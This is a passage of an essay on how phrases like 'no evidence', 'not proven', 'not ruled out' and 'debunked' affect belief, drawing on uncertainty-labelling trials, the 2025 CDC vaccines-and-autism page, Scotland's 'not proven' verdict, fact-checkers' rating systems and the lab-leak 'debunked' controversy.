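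For the reviewers' standard phrases, which come from the GRADE rating system, the combined odds ratio was 1.34, with an interval of 0.79 to 2.28. The phrases may have made no difference, or they may have helped about as much as plain language. Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language "but not GRADE language" was better than no comment, but this result doesn't show that the standard phrases don't work.

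Readers found it harder to judge how uncertain the evidence was. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure". Plain language raised the share choosing it from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway, again among people who saw no margin of error. Adding the margin of error to the plain version lowered these figures to 28% and 37%, because more readers thought the evidence was "very unsure". The margin of error helped some readers understand the range of possible effects, but 73% of all who saw it still got that question wrong.

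The wording also affected what people intended to do. In the United States, 36% of readers who saw neither a margin of error nor a comment on certainty said they would probably wear or recommend glasses during a surge of Covid-19. That share was about 21 percentage points lower among readers who saw both, whether the comment was in plain or standard language.

### What readers assume when nobody mentions quality

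If a writer doesn't say how good the evidence is, readers may assume that it is good. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, tested this with two online experiments in the United States in autumn 2020. They adapted a graphic from The Lancet that put the chance of Covid-19 infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it. The original graphic rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

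In the first experiment, 949 people saw the graphic with a label that described the evidence as high or low in quality or certainty. Those who saw "low" trusted the information less, thought eye protection less effective and were less inclined to wear it. The choice between "quality" and "certainty" made no detectable difference to these ratings.

The second experiment, with 1,191 people, added a version with no label. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

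| Label | Trust in the information | Perceived effectiveness | Intention to wear eye protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 4.07 | 4.11 | 3.48 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 | 3.55 |
| High quality | 4.68 | 4.65 | 3.72 |

Schneider and colleagues conclude that people responded to unlabelled evidence as if it were of high quality. The differences between "no label" and "high quality" were not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they were zero. On trust and effectiveness, the unlabelled version scored about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high". A safer conclusion is that people give unlabelled evidence more credit than they would if they knew it was weak. The paper also suggests that readers may instead start from a neutral view and react more strongly to bad news about quality than to good news. Differences in intention were not significant this time.

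Schneider and colleagues see an ethical dilemma in being open about weak evidence, because doing so can reduce trust and make people less likely to follow health advice. But the trust score came from ratings of how trustworthy, accurate and reliable the information was. Weak evidence is less reliable, so people who learn that it is weak ought to give it a lower score. A loss of trust in the person or organization that disclosed the weakness would be more worrying, but none of the three main measures covered that.

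### A trial in which caveats made little difference

In a German trial, statements of uncertainty hardly affected what readers believed (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020, *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*). The researchers asked people to imagine that they had tinnitus and that several treatments had already failed. Each person then read one of eight summaries of the evidence for Oroxil, a fictitious drug.

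The most confident summary read, "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus." The others stated that studies "indicate" that it "may" do so, and six of them added that it was not yet possible to judge the drug fully. Some also gave reasons: few people had taken part in the studies, the manufacturer had not published all of them, or the participants had been exposed to loud noise at work and might not be typical. The final sample was 1,633 people.

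Neither the choice between "show" and "indicate" nor the type of reason for doubt made a statistically significant difference to how effective people thought the drug was. The number of reasons had a small and uneven effect. The share of readers who said Oroxil may possibly help was 51.8% with one reason, 56.3% with two, and 47.2% with three. The overall difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the versions with one and three reasons did not differ significantly. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to take the drug averaged 3.32 after the most confident summary and 3.20 after the one with three reasons for doubt.

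These figures don't necessarily mean that readers ignored the caveats. If you have read that studies indicate a drug may reduce tinnitus, "may possibly help" is a sensible answer, even after you learn that the studies were small. More surprisingly, only 14.9% of people who read the confident summary said that the benefit was proven, while 51.8% of them also chose "may possibly help". Many readers seem to have been doubtful already, like the Norwegians in the trial about glasses, so the caveats had less room to change their answers.

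Büchter and colleagues offer several other explanations. The summaries gave figures for how many people the drug helped, and readers may have confused uncertainty about those figures with the fact that a drug doesn't help everyone. The caveats came after the main finding and used neutral language. In the scenario, other treatments had failed, so people may have felt they had little to lose by trying the drug.

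### Why the results differ

Participants in the trials were asked different questions. Holst and colleagues saw their clearest improvement when they asked whether enough was known, which a statement about certainty practically answers. Büchter and colleagues asked whether the drug worked. Someone can learn that the evidence is weak and still think the treatment probably helps, so the statement can change their answer about how much is known without changing their answer about whether the drug works.

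The warnings also differed. Readers who see "Quality of evidence: low" know what to make of a figure. Those who see "Only a small number of people took part" have to work out why that matters, which is hard for anyone who has never thought about sample sizes. Büchter and colleagues cite a trial of drug information in which explaining what the uncertainty meant changed people's intention to take a drug by 12 and 19 percentage points. Position may also have mattered, since Schneider and colleagues put their label on a simple graphic and, in the second experiment, kept it in view above the questions.

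Some of the disagreement may reflect the size of the trials. Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, with about 400 people for each label, found that the "low quality" label reduced perceived effectiveness slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations compared with no label. Büchter and colleagues had about 190 people for most of their summaries, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss such an effect about half the time. Their trial is good evidence that its caveats did not have a large effect on belief, but it could easily have missed a small one.

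Together, the trials suggest that readers are more likely to take in a short, plain judgement about the evidence than a list of its faults. They don't establish this, because no trial compared the two approaches using the same claim and questions.

### When weak support lowers belief

Mentioning weak evidence for a claim can make people believe it less than if they had heard no evidence. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) named this the weak evidence effect in *When good evidence goes bad*. They asked people to predict the outcomes of public policies. Those who read weak supporting evidence thought success less likely than those who read none, even though people who judged the evidence separately agreed that it was supportive. In another experiment, weak favourable evidence made people less willing to bet on the outcome of the 2010 US congressional elections.

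Weak evidence for a claim can make people less confident in it, although by Bayes' theorem even weak support should raise their confidence a little. Fernbach and colleagues think people focus on the weak cause in front of them and forget the others. Suppose someone asks you whether car use in a town will fall next year. You might think of petrol prices, new bus routes and people working from home. But if you first hear that the council has put up some posters about cycling, you may think mainly about the posters and decide that they won't achieve much.

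However, it is sometimes reasonable to lower your confidence in a claim after hearing only weak evidence for it. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) analyses faint praise. If a referee who knows James well and wants him to get the job can say only that he is polite and punctual, there is probably nothing better to say. This inference is an argument from ignorance, and it is a good one if the referee would have mentioned any greater strengths. Fernbach and colleagues ran an experiment to rule out this kind of explanation for their results, but it may still apply when people listen to someone they consider an expert.

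If a user asks whether magnesium helps with sleep and an AI assistant mentions one small study that found a slight improvement, the user may assume that this is the best evidence available. That is a fair assumption if the assistant has searched thoroughly, but not if it mentioned the first study it found. The user could then become too sceptical that magnesium helps, even though the assistant's statement was true and mildly favourable.

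The trials on glasses, eye protection and tinnitus can't show whether this happened to their readers, because everyone in them read some evidence in favour of the treatment and there was no comparison group that had read none. The "low quality" label, however, lowered belief among people who all saw the same figures.

### Disclaimers on homeopathic products

Homeopathic remedies have provided a commercial test of the phrase "no scientific evidence". Homeopathy tries to treat symptoms with minute doses of substances that cause similar symptoms in healthy people. Many of the products are so dilute that none of the original substance is detectable (Federal Register, 2016). In November 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, announced that it would hold health claims about these products to the same standard of scientific evidence as similar claims about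 other products.

Most homeopathic products can't meet that standard. Under the policy, sellers could still avoid misleading people by making clear that there is no scientific evidence that the product works and that the claims rest only on theories from the 1700s that most modern medical experts reject. But the FTC warned that this disclosure might not be enough, because it contradicts the claim that the product works. A shopper who sees "relieves cold symptoms" in large letters and "no scientific evidence" underneath has to decide which to believe, and may assume that the shop wouldn't sell something useless.

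The FTC also commissioned consumer research and described it in a staff report. HBW Insight's *OTC Homeopathy Group Revises Label Disclaimers In Light Of FTC Scrutiny* (2018) reports that the American Association of Homeopathic Pharmacists recommended a disclaimer saying that claims are not based on accepted medical evidence. The association said its own research showed that this wording was clear to consumers.

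The association has an obvious interest in the result, and clarity is the wrong thing to measure, because shoppers may understand every word of a disclaimer and still conclude that the product has passed a scientific test. The industry's wording is also weaker than the FTC's. "Not based on accepted medical evidence" lets readers think that good evidence exists but doctors refuse to accept it, which some buyers of homeopathic remedies may already believe.

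### An experiment on the bare sentence

Cummings told her readers about the search, the randomised trials dealt with weak evidence rather than none, and the disclaimers appear next to a sales claim. To isolate the effect of the bare sentence, researchers could invent a supplement, so that nobody has an opinion about it, and randomly assign people to read one of these:

- There is no evidence that the supplement improves sleep.
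- There is no evidence that the supplement improves sleep, because nobody has studied it.
- There is no evidence that the supplement improves sleep, and five large trials have looked for an effect.
- The supplement is sold as a sleep aid.

Everyone would then estimate how likely the supplement is to work and say whether they think anyone has tested it. If people who read the first sentence answered like those who read the third, the bare phrase would be leading them to assume a thorough search that may never have happened. If they answered like those who read the second, they would be taking the phrase more literally than its critics fear. Comparing these groups with the last one would show whether saying "there is no evidence" lowers belief at all, and whether adding "because nobody has studied it" prevents that.

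## "Not proven" and "not ruled out"

Someone who calls a claim "not proven" means the evidence for it falls short of some standard, but rarely says which one. In court, by contrast, the law settles in advance which side has the burden of proof, meaning which side must supply the evidence and loses if it supplies none. The law also sets the standard of proof, or how strong that evidence must be. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, the person suing has the burden but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

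The same claim can fail in a criminal court and succeed in a civil one. In 1995 a California jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the killings. The civil jury heard some new evidence, but the verdicts could have differed without it. A juror who was 80% sure that Simpson did it should have acquitted him in the first trial and found against him in the second.

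Outside court, people often say "not proven" without stating the standard of proof. Suppose a pregnant friend asks whether ginger helps with nausea. A drug regulator would want good trials before letting a company sell ginger as a medicine, and by that standard "not proven" could be true whether the chance that ginger works is 2% or 85%. Your friend already has some ginger in the kitchen and would like to know how likely it is to help.

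"Not ruled out" has the same problem, because saying that studies have not ruled out a link means that nobody has proven there is no link. Ruling out a link can mean showing that it is too unlikely to worry about, which scientists do all the time, or reducing its probability to zero, which they almost never do.

### The CDC page on vaccines and autism

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its web page about vaccines and autism. On the old page, the agency had said that studies "have shown that there is no link", according to Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026). On the new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency argues that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a link between infant vaccines and autism. The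 CDC is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., campaigned against vaccines for many years.

The argument on the page goes roughly like this:

1. A federal agency should make a health claim only if evidence supports it.
2. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a claim about all childhood vaccines.
3. No study supports that claim for the seven vaccines that American babies receive before their first birthday.
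4. Researchers have studied the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but only with observational studies, which have flaws and cannot settle the matter.
5. Studies have therefore not ruled out that vaccines cause autism.
6. So "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based.

Part of this is reasonable. The Data Quality Act does require federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of what they publish, and the old sentence covered every vaccine. CDC cites four reviews of DTaP, the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and related vaccines. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, found no data on whether an earlier version of the vaccine was linked to autism. In 2012 it called the evidence on DTaP "inadequate to accept or reject" a causal relationship, and reviews for HHS in 2014 and 2021 reached the same conclusion. Someone who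 reads "vaccines do not cause autism" as a claim about each individual vaccine can fairly object that these reviewers didn't conclude that about DTaP. An HHS spokesman called the change a "common-sense update" reflecting a commitment to transparency.

The argument fails at the last step, because a claim can be evidence-based without excluding every other possibility. Finding no link reduces the probability of one to zero only if the study was sure to detect any link that existed, and no medical study is. If CDC had to exclude every possibility, it could not tell anyone that wearing a seat belt doesn't cause diabetes. In the FactCheck.org article *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based*, psychiatry professor David Mandell points out that nobody has proven that driving during pregnancy doesn't cause autism, so by the page's logic pregnant women should stop driving.

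A railway timetable can show that a train doesn't stop at Hatfield, so it is a little too simple to say, as several critics do, that science can't prove a negative. A vaccine study can show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size, so the useful question is how small an effect the study could have detected.

Research on the MMR vaccine could have detected quite a small increase in autism risk. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the vaccine were 7% less likely to be diagnosed with autism, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% less likely to 2% more likely. Judging by the width of that interval, the study had roughly a 98% chance of getting a significant result if the vaccine raised the risk by 20%, and a little over a 50% chance if it raised the risk by 10%. A good chance of detecting a 1% increase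 would have required more than 100 million children.

Nobody has ruled out a tiny effect, and nobody ever will. But the page points to the rise in autism diagnoses since the 1980s, which is far too large for a tiny effect to explain. If MMR had caused much of that rise, the Danish study would almost certainly have detected it.

CDC also objects that observational studies can't prove causation and may overlook vulnerable groups of children. Such studies can mislead. If parents who already had an autistic child tended to avoid the vaccine, the unvaccinated group would contain more children at high risk, which could hide a real harm. Hviid and colleagues therefore looked separately at children with autistic siblings and found no increase in risk among them either. A randomised trial would be more convincing, but researchers would have to leave some children unprotected against measles on purpose.

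The statement that no studies support the safety of the other infant vaccines is also misleading. Researchers have mostly tested suspected ingredients rather than individual vaccines, first thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and then the aluminium compounds that strengthen the immune response. In July 2025 a Danish team including Hviid published a study of more than 1.2 million children, which found no association between the aluminium in their vaccines and autism.

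The CDC mentions this study but picks out results from the study's supplement that seem to show harm, including a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born in certain years. The journal's editor replied that the secondary analyses included over 540 comparisons. At the usual threshold for significance, about 27 of those would be significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect, and about half of them would point towards harm.

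The page applies a much lower standard to evidence for a link between vaccines and autism. It includes a correlation between aluminium in vaccines and the national rise in autism as grounds for further study, although Mandell calls this type of comparison the weakest in epidemiology. One of its key points is that health authorities have "ignored" studies supporting a link, yet further down CDC describes how reviewers considered two such studies and explains why they discounted one. The publisher of the other, on the hepatitis B vaccine, retracted it in May 2026 after a statistical reviewer found "fundamental methodological flaws", as NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that July. The study was still on the page in September.

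### Who has to prove what

Hviid told FactCheck.org that the page was "a reversal of the burden of proof". The epidemiologist Hassan Vally agrees in The Medical Republic's *US CDC abandons science*, arguing that anyone who contradicts a scientific consensus must supply the evidence. Fact-checkers also generally expect the person making a claim to support it.

They are right about this case, but the burden of proof doesn't always fall on the person who alleges harm. Before a company can sell a new vaccine, it must show regulators that the vaccine is acceptably safe, and few parents would want otherwise. But the company can't test for every condition that someone might later blame on the vaccine. Once a vaccine has passed its trials and millions of children have received it, it is reasonable to ask anyone who suspects a particular harm for some evidence.

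Even someone who thinks the burden of proof should stay with the vaccine's defenders needs to say what evidence would meet it. The CDC promises to update the page with "gold-standard science" but doesn't say what result it would accept as ruling out a link. Without such a standard, the defenders can't meet that burden, however many children they study.

### The change of July 2026

The heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" stayed on the page throughout, with an asterisk. At first, CDC explained in a footnote that it had kept the heading because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Republican doctor Bill Cassidy, had voted to confirm Kennedy after receiving promises about vaccines. The footnote strongly implied that the agency no longer believed the heading.

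In July 2026, when the administration needed Cassidy's support for its nominee to run the agency, CDC replaced the footnote with "Scientists have not identified the root causes of autism" and a promise of updates as reliable new evidence becomes available. Cassidy called this a "sign of good faith", according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee but pumps brakes*, and backed the nominee. But Disability Scoop reported that the rest of the page was unchanged, including the sentence about what studies have not ruled out, and that Cassidy still considered it wrong.

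The new footnote may be more misleading than the old one, which was obviously about politics. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of autism researchers, said it was false that scientists don't know what causes autism, because they know a great deal, mainly about genetics. Even if scientists didn't know the causes, that would be no reason to doubt the heading. A doctor can rule out a heart attack before knowing what is causing a patient's chest pain.

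On 10 August President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines. The order didn't mention autism, but Trump publicly blamed vaccines for the increase in cases. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had by then run for more than a year and missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link. The people running the research presumably hoped to find a link, so their failure to find one would be evidence against it if they had searched well. Outsiders can't tell how good the search was, because it has been done in secret.

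### People who aren't sure

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 66% had heard or read that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Fewer than one in ten thought this was definitely true, and at least half chose "probably true" or "probably false".

In an April 2025 poll, 63% of people had heard the claim and fewer than 5% thought it definitely true, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025). TechTarget reported from the same poll that 34% thought it definitely false and nearly a quarter thought it definitely or probably true. That leaves about six in ten people in between, with roughly twice as many leaning towards false as towards true.

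Given the poll's wording, someone who suspects that vaccines cause autism, but accepts that nobody has proven it, could truthfully answer "false". So the poll may miss some of the people most likely to agree that a link has not been ruled out.

The phrase "not ruled out" is likely to influence people who are unsure, because it is strictly true and they can accept it without giving up a firm belief. It also implies that the possibility is serious, since people don't usually mention a possibility unless they take it seriously. An agency could truthfully say of any babysitter in the country that it had not ruled out that they were a thief, but if it said this about yours, you would probably look for another.

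Six months after the new page appeared, KFF found no notable change in views of the MMR claim. The poll had a margin of error of three percentage points, so it could have missed a small shift. Many people will never have seen the page, and some who did may have discounted it, since KFF had found earlier in 2026 that trust in the CDC was at a low.

Small shifts could still matter among parents. In the May poll, 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines thought the MMR claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 30% of those who had kept up. Belief was also more common among adults who asked AI tools for health advice at least weekly (35%) than among those who never did (20%). Neither comparison shows cause and effect, since people who already distrust doctors may be more likely both to skip vaccines and to ask a chatbot. But these figures do mean that assistants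 are often talking to people who haven't made up their minds.

### Scotland's third verdict

Until the end of 2025, juries in Scotland could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals and had the same legal effect, including the same protection against a second trial. No statute defined the difference, and appeal judges discouraged trial judges from explaining it to jurors.

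The phrase "not proven" once had a clearer purpose. In the late seventeenth century, Scottish juries decided whether particular facts were "proven" or "not proven", and the judge decided what followed from their findings. In 1728 a jury insisted on its right to declare a man "not guilty", and after that juries could acquit with either verdict.

For the Scottish Government's *Scottish Jury Research* (2019), Ormston, Chalmers and colleagues showed 64 mock juries (969 people in all) a film of a rape or assault trial and recorded their discussions. Some jurors thought the "not proven" verdict was for a defendant who was probably guilty but whom the prosecution had failed to prove guilty. Others used it as a compromise when the jury was divided. Some wrongly believed that it allowed the prosecution to try the person again. When juries with all three verdicts available decided to acquit, they mostly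 preferred "not proven" to "not guilty".

Under the criminal standard, "not guilty" already means only that the prosecution did not prove its case. But when jurors can also acquit with "not proven", it is natural for them to assume that the two verdicts mean different things, and that "not guilty" is for people who are really innocent. An assistant can create the same impression by accident. If it tells a user that one rumour is false and another is not proven, the user will probably take the second more seriously, even if the assistant was only varying its wording.

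The Scottish Parliament voted in September 2025 to abolish the "not proven" verdict. The Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 30 October and removed the verdict from trials starting on or after 1 January 2026. The mock jury research had suggested that without it, more jurors would favour conviction in finely balanced cases. The Act also raised the majority needed for a guilty verdict from eight of the 15 jurors to ten.

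### When both phrases are true

The claim that the DTaP vaccine causes autism is a hard case for an assistant because it has not been proven and, by the strict standard, has not been ruled out. An assistant could truthfully tell a parent either of these things, and its choice might affect whether the parent books the appointment or puts it off.

Saying "it is neither proven nor ruled out" would be fairer than using either phrase alone, but not much more helpful, because it sounds like even odds. The parent needs to know how likely a link is and why. There is little direct evidence, as the 2012 reviewers found only one study of DTaP and autism. It reported an association, but they discounted it because it relied on a passive reporting system and had no unvaccinated children for comparison.

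The indirect evidence is much better. People suspect DTaP largely because of its aluminium, of which it contains more per dose than any other infant vaccine, and the study of 1.2 million Danish children tested that suspicion. The parent also has to decide something now, so the harm that the vaccine prevents is relevant. An assistant could answer:

"DTaP is very unlikely to cause autism. Few studies have looked at whether DTaP in particular is linked to autism, so expert reviews have said they can't settle the question. But people mainly suspect the aluminium in the vaccine, and a study of 1.2 million Danish children found no link between aluminium in vaccines and autism. DTaP protects against whooping cough, which can kill babies."

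This takes four sentences and uses neither "not proven" nor "not ruled out". If the parent then asks whether anyone has proven that DTaP doesn't cause autism, the assistant can say no without alarming them, because they already know what kind of proof is missing.

What an assistant should add depends on the claim. In September 2025 the Trump administration warned that taking Tylenol (paracetamol) during pregnancy can cause autism. When KFF began polling a day later, 77% of adults had heard the claim, 4% thought it definitely true and 35% definitely false. "Not proven" and "not ruled out" are both true here too, but there is far more direct evidence than for DTaP. Some studies have found a small association. *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism* (Ahlqvist et al., 2024) also found one among nearly 2.5 million Swedish children, but it disappeared in a comparison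 of siblings, who share a mother and many of the same genes. An assistant should tell a pregnant woman with a fever about that comparison, and also that a high fever can itself be a risk to the baby.

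## "False", "debunked" and "unproven" in fact-checking

People who object to the CDC page often reply that the link between vaccines and autism "has been debunked". That is a much stronger statement than "not proven", because it means someone examined the claim and showed it to be wrong. A claim that nobody has examined, or that was examined inconclusively, has not been debunked, however implausible it sounds.

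Journalists use several other words as if they meant much the same. Suppose there is a rumour that the bakery on your street puts sawdust in its bread. Each of these sentences makes sense:

- "It is false that the bakery uses sawdust, though nobody has ever checked." A claim is false if it doesn't match the facts, whether or not anyone has looked into it.
- "The rumour was baseless when he started it, but it turned out to be true." A baseless claim is one that the speaker had no good grounds for making.
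- "She said without evidence that the bakery used sawdust, then produced the receipts a day later." The phrase "without evidence" describes what a speaker offered at the time.
- "The rumour is unproven, although a neighbour saw sacks of sawdust going in." There can be some evidence for an unproven claim, as long as it falls short of the standard of proof.

"Debunked" means that someone checked a claim and found it false. It is therefore a contradiction to say "The rumour has been debunked, though nobody has ever checked it" or "The rumour was debunked, but it turned out to be true". Anyone who uses the word, including an AI assistant, should be able to say who debunked the claim and what they found.

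### How fact-checkers define their ratings

Most fact-checkers attach a verdict label, such as "false" or "unproven", to each claim they check. Their published definitions of these labels differ most for claims that nobody can settle.

PolitiFact, an American site that mainly checks politicians, has no label for unsettled claims. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) lists the six ratings on its "Truth-O-Meter": True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire, which is for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. "Half True" means that a statement is partly accurate but leaves out important details, so it doesn't cover unsettled claims.

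Snopes rates a claim "Unproven" when it has examined the available evidence and found it inconclusive or self-contradictory. Claims with this rating vary widely in how likely they are, so a reader who sees only the label can't tell how plausible a claim is. One is that the anthropologist Margaret Mead called a healed thigh bone the first sign of civilisation, which she may well have said. Another is that ice sinking in a drink means someone has spiked it, which experts told Snopes was far-fetched.

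Science Feedback, which asks scientists to help check claims about climate and health, ranks claims by credibility. Its *Process* assigns low credibility to "Unsupported" claims and very low credibility to "Inaccurate" or "Incorrect" ones. "Inaccurate" is for statements of fact that contradict the available data, and "Incorrect" is for explanations whose predictions have failed. Keeping "Unsupported" separate from both is sensible, but the label covers both claims made without an adequate reference and claims that the available evidence doesn't support. A true claim can therefore be "Unsupported", for example if someone says that smoking causes lung cancer but cites only an unreliable source.

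The British charity Full Fact does not rate claims. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that ratings can be "reductive" and that a claim is often neither simply true nor simply false. *How we fact check* describes what Full Fact does instead, which is to open each article with a short summary of the claim and the conclusion. The summary can therefore state that there are no reliable figures either way.

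Several smaller organizations have a separate label for unsettled claims. FactCheckNI's *For your consideration* introduced "unsubstantiated" for cases where there is too little information to support or reject a claim. In South Sudan, 211 Check uses "unproven" when public evidence neither proves nor disproves a statement, and adds that more research is needed. Namibia Fact Check's *We’re launching our revised and updated ratings* (2024) has two labels. "No data" means that the checkers could not find or obtain any data, and "unproven" means that they assessed the claim and could not prove it. These labels nearly separate untested claims from those that have fallen short of a standard, though "could not be proved" would also fit a claim that is plainly false.

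Dubawa (2026), a West African fact-checker, instead treats "insufficient evidence" as a kind of "misleading". Its definition mainly covers urban myths and things nobody can measure. But a person can honestly pass on an unverifiable story, and "misleading" will sound like an accusation to many readers.

### When an unsupported claim becomes a "false" one

PolitiFact places the burden of proof on the speaker. Adair writes that people who make factual claims "should be able to provide evidence to back them up". The site's reporters also try to verify the claim. If they can't, PolitiFact rules against the speaker, usually with a rating near the bottom of the scale because it has no rating for "unproven".

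In the summer of 2012, the Democratic senator Harry Reid said that Mitt Romney, the Republican candidate for president, had paid no taxes for ten years. Reid attributed this to an investor he would not name. Romney had not released his tax returns for those years, so no outsider could check. PolitiFact rated the claim Pants on Fire. It had some contrary evidence, because tax experts thought it very unlikely that someone with Romney's investments could have avoided tax for so long, but it also relied heavily on Reid's lack of solid evidence for such an extreme claim.

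That September, Romney's accountants stated that he had owed federal income tax in each of the previous 20 years. So PolitiFact seems to have been right. But when it published the rating, it knew only that Reid had no good grounds for his accusation and that the accusation was improbable, not that it was false.

A good argument for the rule is that politicians would make uncheckable accusations against their rivals more often if the worst rating they could get was "unproven". The label might even help them, since people tend to take it to mean "probably guilty", as some of the Scottish mock jurors did. But a fact-checker can criticise a speaker for having no evidence without declaring the claim false. The local news site Voice of San Diego uses the rating "Unfounded" in its *Fact Check* to call out people who make statements that evidence can neither confirm nor disprove.

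An assistant has less reason to adopt PolitiFact's rule. Someone who asks it about a rumour usually didn't start the rumour, and probably cares more about whether Romney paid his taxes than about whether Reid behaved well.

Adair also sets out the rule that PolitiFact bases its ratings on the information available when the statement was made. This is fair to speakers, but an old rating may no longer describe the evidence. Readers may not notice, and AI models trained on old articles may not account for the change.

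### Did Covid-19 come from a laboratory?

The best-known misuse of "debunked" came early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The virus first appeared in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses, and people soon suggested that it had come from there. That suggestion can mean several things:

- Researchers were studying a natural virus and it escaped by accident.
- Researchers had modified a virus and it escaped by accident.
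- Someone released a virus on purpose.

Evidence against one version of a claim isn't necessarily evidence against the others. In February 2020, Senator Tom Cotton said that officials should investigate the laboratory. The Washington Post reported this under a headline that called it a "conspiracy theory that was already debunked", and quoted Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University. Media Matters' *Tucker Carlson asks his guest about Steve Bannon's debunked coronavirus theory* also quoted him, to support its use of "debunked" for the story that the virus had been "engineered and leaked". But in the quoted remark, Ebright said there was no sign of an engineered virus. He didn't mention leaks there, and he later complained that the Post had left out his statements supporting the idea of an accident.

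Cotton distinguished four possibilities in a series of tweets, although Ebright points out that he did so only after the Post's story had appeared online. Cotton thought a natural origin was most likely, followed by an accident during legitimate research, then the escape of an engineered weapon. He thought a deliberate release was very unlikely. Ebright called Cotton "irresponsible" for an earlier television interview in which he seemed open to a link with biological warfare. A journalism ethics expert who watched the same interview thought he was "pretty nuanced".

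PolitiFact was more careful about which claim it was checking, but too confident in its verdict. In September 2020, the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus was man-made and that China had released it intentionally. Funke (2020), in *Tucker Carlson guest airs debunked conspiracy theory*, rated her first claim Pants on Fire, saying the virus's genetic structure "rules out" laboratory manipulation. He added that the genetic structure did not rule out an accident involving a virus under study.

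Not all the experts he quoted were so sure. Anthony Fauci, then the most prominent US infectious disease official, had said the evidence was "very, very strongly leaning" against deliberate manipulation. A spokeswoman for the World Health Organization had called an animal origin "probable, likely". The firmest statement came from an article in Nature Medicine that March, which said its analyses "clearly show" that the virus was not a laboratory construct.

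The case against engineering was partly an argument from ignorance. Funke reasoned that if someone had altered the virus, there would be evidence in its genome, and there wasn't any. Crude engineering probably would have left a trace, but since the early 2000s virologists have been able to assemble coronavirus genomes without leaving visible joins. The clean genome was therefore evidence against engineering but didn't rule it out. It was almost no evidence against the possibility that a natural virus had escaped by accident, because the genome would look the same whether the virus reached people from a laboratory or from a bat.

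In May 2021, PolitiFact removed the check from its database. Its editors explained that the assertion that the virus could not have been manipulated was now more widely disputed among researchers. They considered the claim they had checked "unsupported by evidence and in dispute". That verdict is reasonable, but the Truth-O-Meter has no rating for it.

The Washington Post corrected its Cotton story later that month, removing "debunked" and "conspiracy theory" because "then as now, there was no determination about the origins of the virus". The new headline calls Cotton's idea a "fringe theory that scientists have disputed", according to The Hill's *Washington Post issues correction on 2020 report on Tom Cotton, lab-leak theory*. The New York Times did not change its similar story, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Cotton's theory on virus origin no longer dismissed* (2021).

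Nobody had debunked the claim in the first place, so the usual defence of such mistakes, that the science changed, can be fair in other cases but doesn't apply here. Ebright told the Democrat-Gazette that the science hadn't changed and that most of the evidence available in May 2021 had been available 15 months earlier. He is not a neutral witness, because he had long favoured the laboratory explanation, but the Post conceded the same point with the words "then as now".

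Official opinion in the United States has since moved towards a leak. In 2023 the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident, while four other intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, nearly all with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton, in *Chairman Cotton Statement on CIA Findings on Covid Origins* (2025), welcomed this as a finding that a leak was "the most plausible explanation". But the CIA had low confidence in its judgement and still considered both origins plausible.

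The administration has gone much further than the CIA did. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) calls a leak "the true origins of Covid-19" in its title. In June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) described research at the Wuhan laboratory as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak" in *Press Releases 2026* (2026). The early headlines showed that a view's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is true.

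ODNI also released nearly 400 pages of records. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* summarises one of them, a May 2020 assessment by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which concluded that all the conditions necessary for an accidental release of a modified virus were present in Wuhan. That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it shows only that such an accident could have happened. IANS's *ODNI claims Fauci shaped Covid analysis* (2026) reported that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, said other documents showed Fauci had influenced the agencies' assessments. If so, there is less reason to rely on those assessments, but that isn't direct evidence about the virus either.

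An expert group that advises the World Health Organization reported in June 2025 that the available evidence suggested the virus came from animals. It could not rule out a lab leak because China had not provided the information the group needed.

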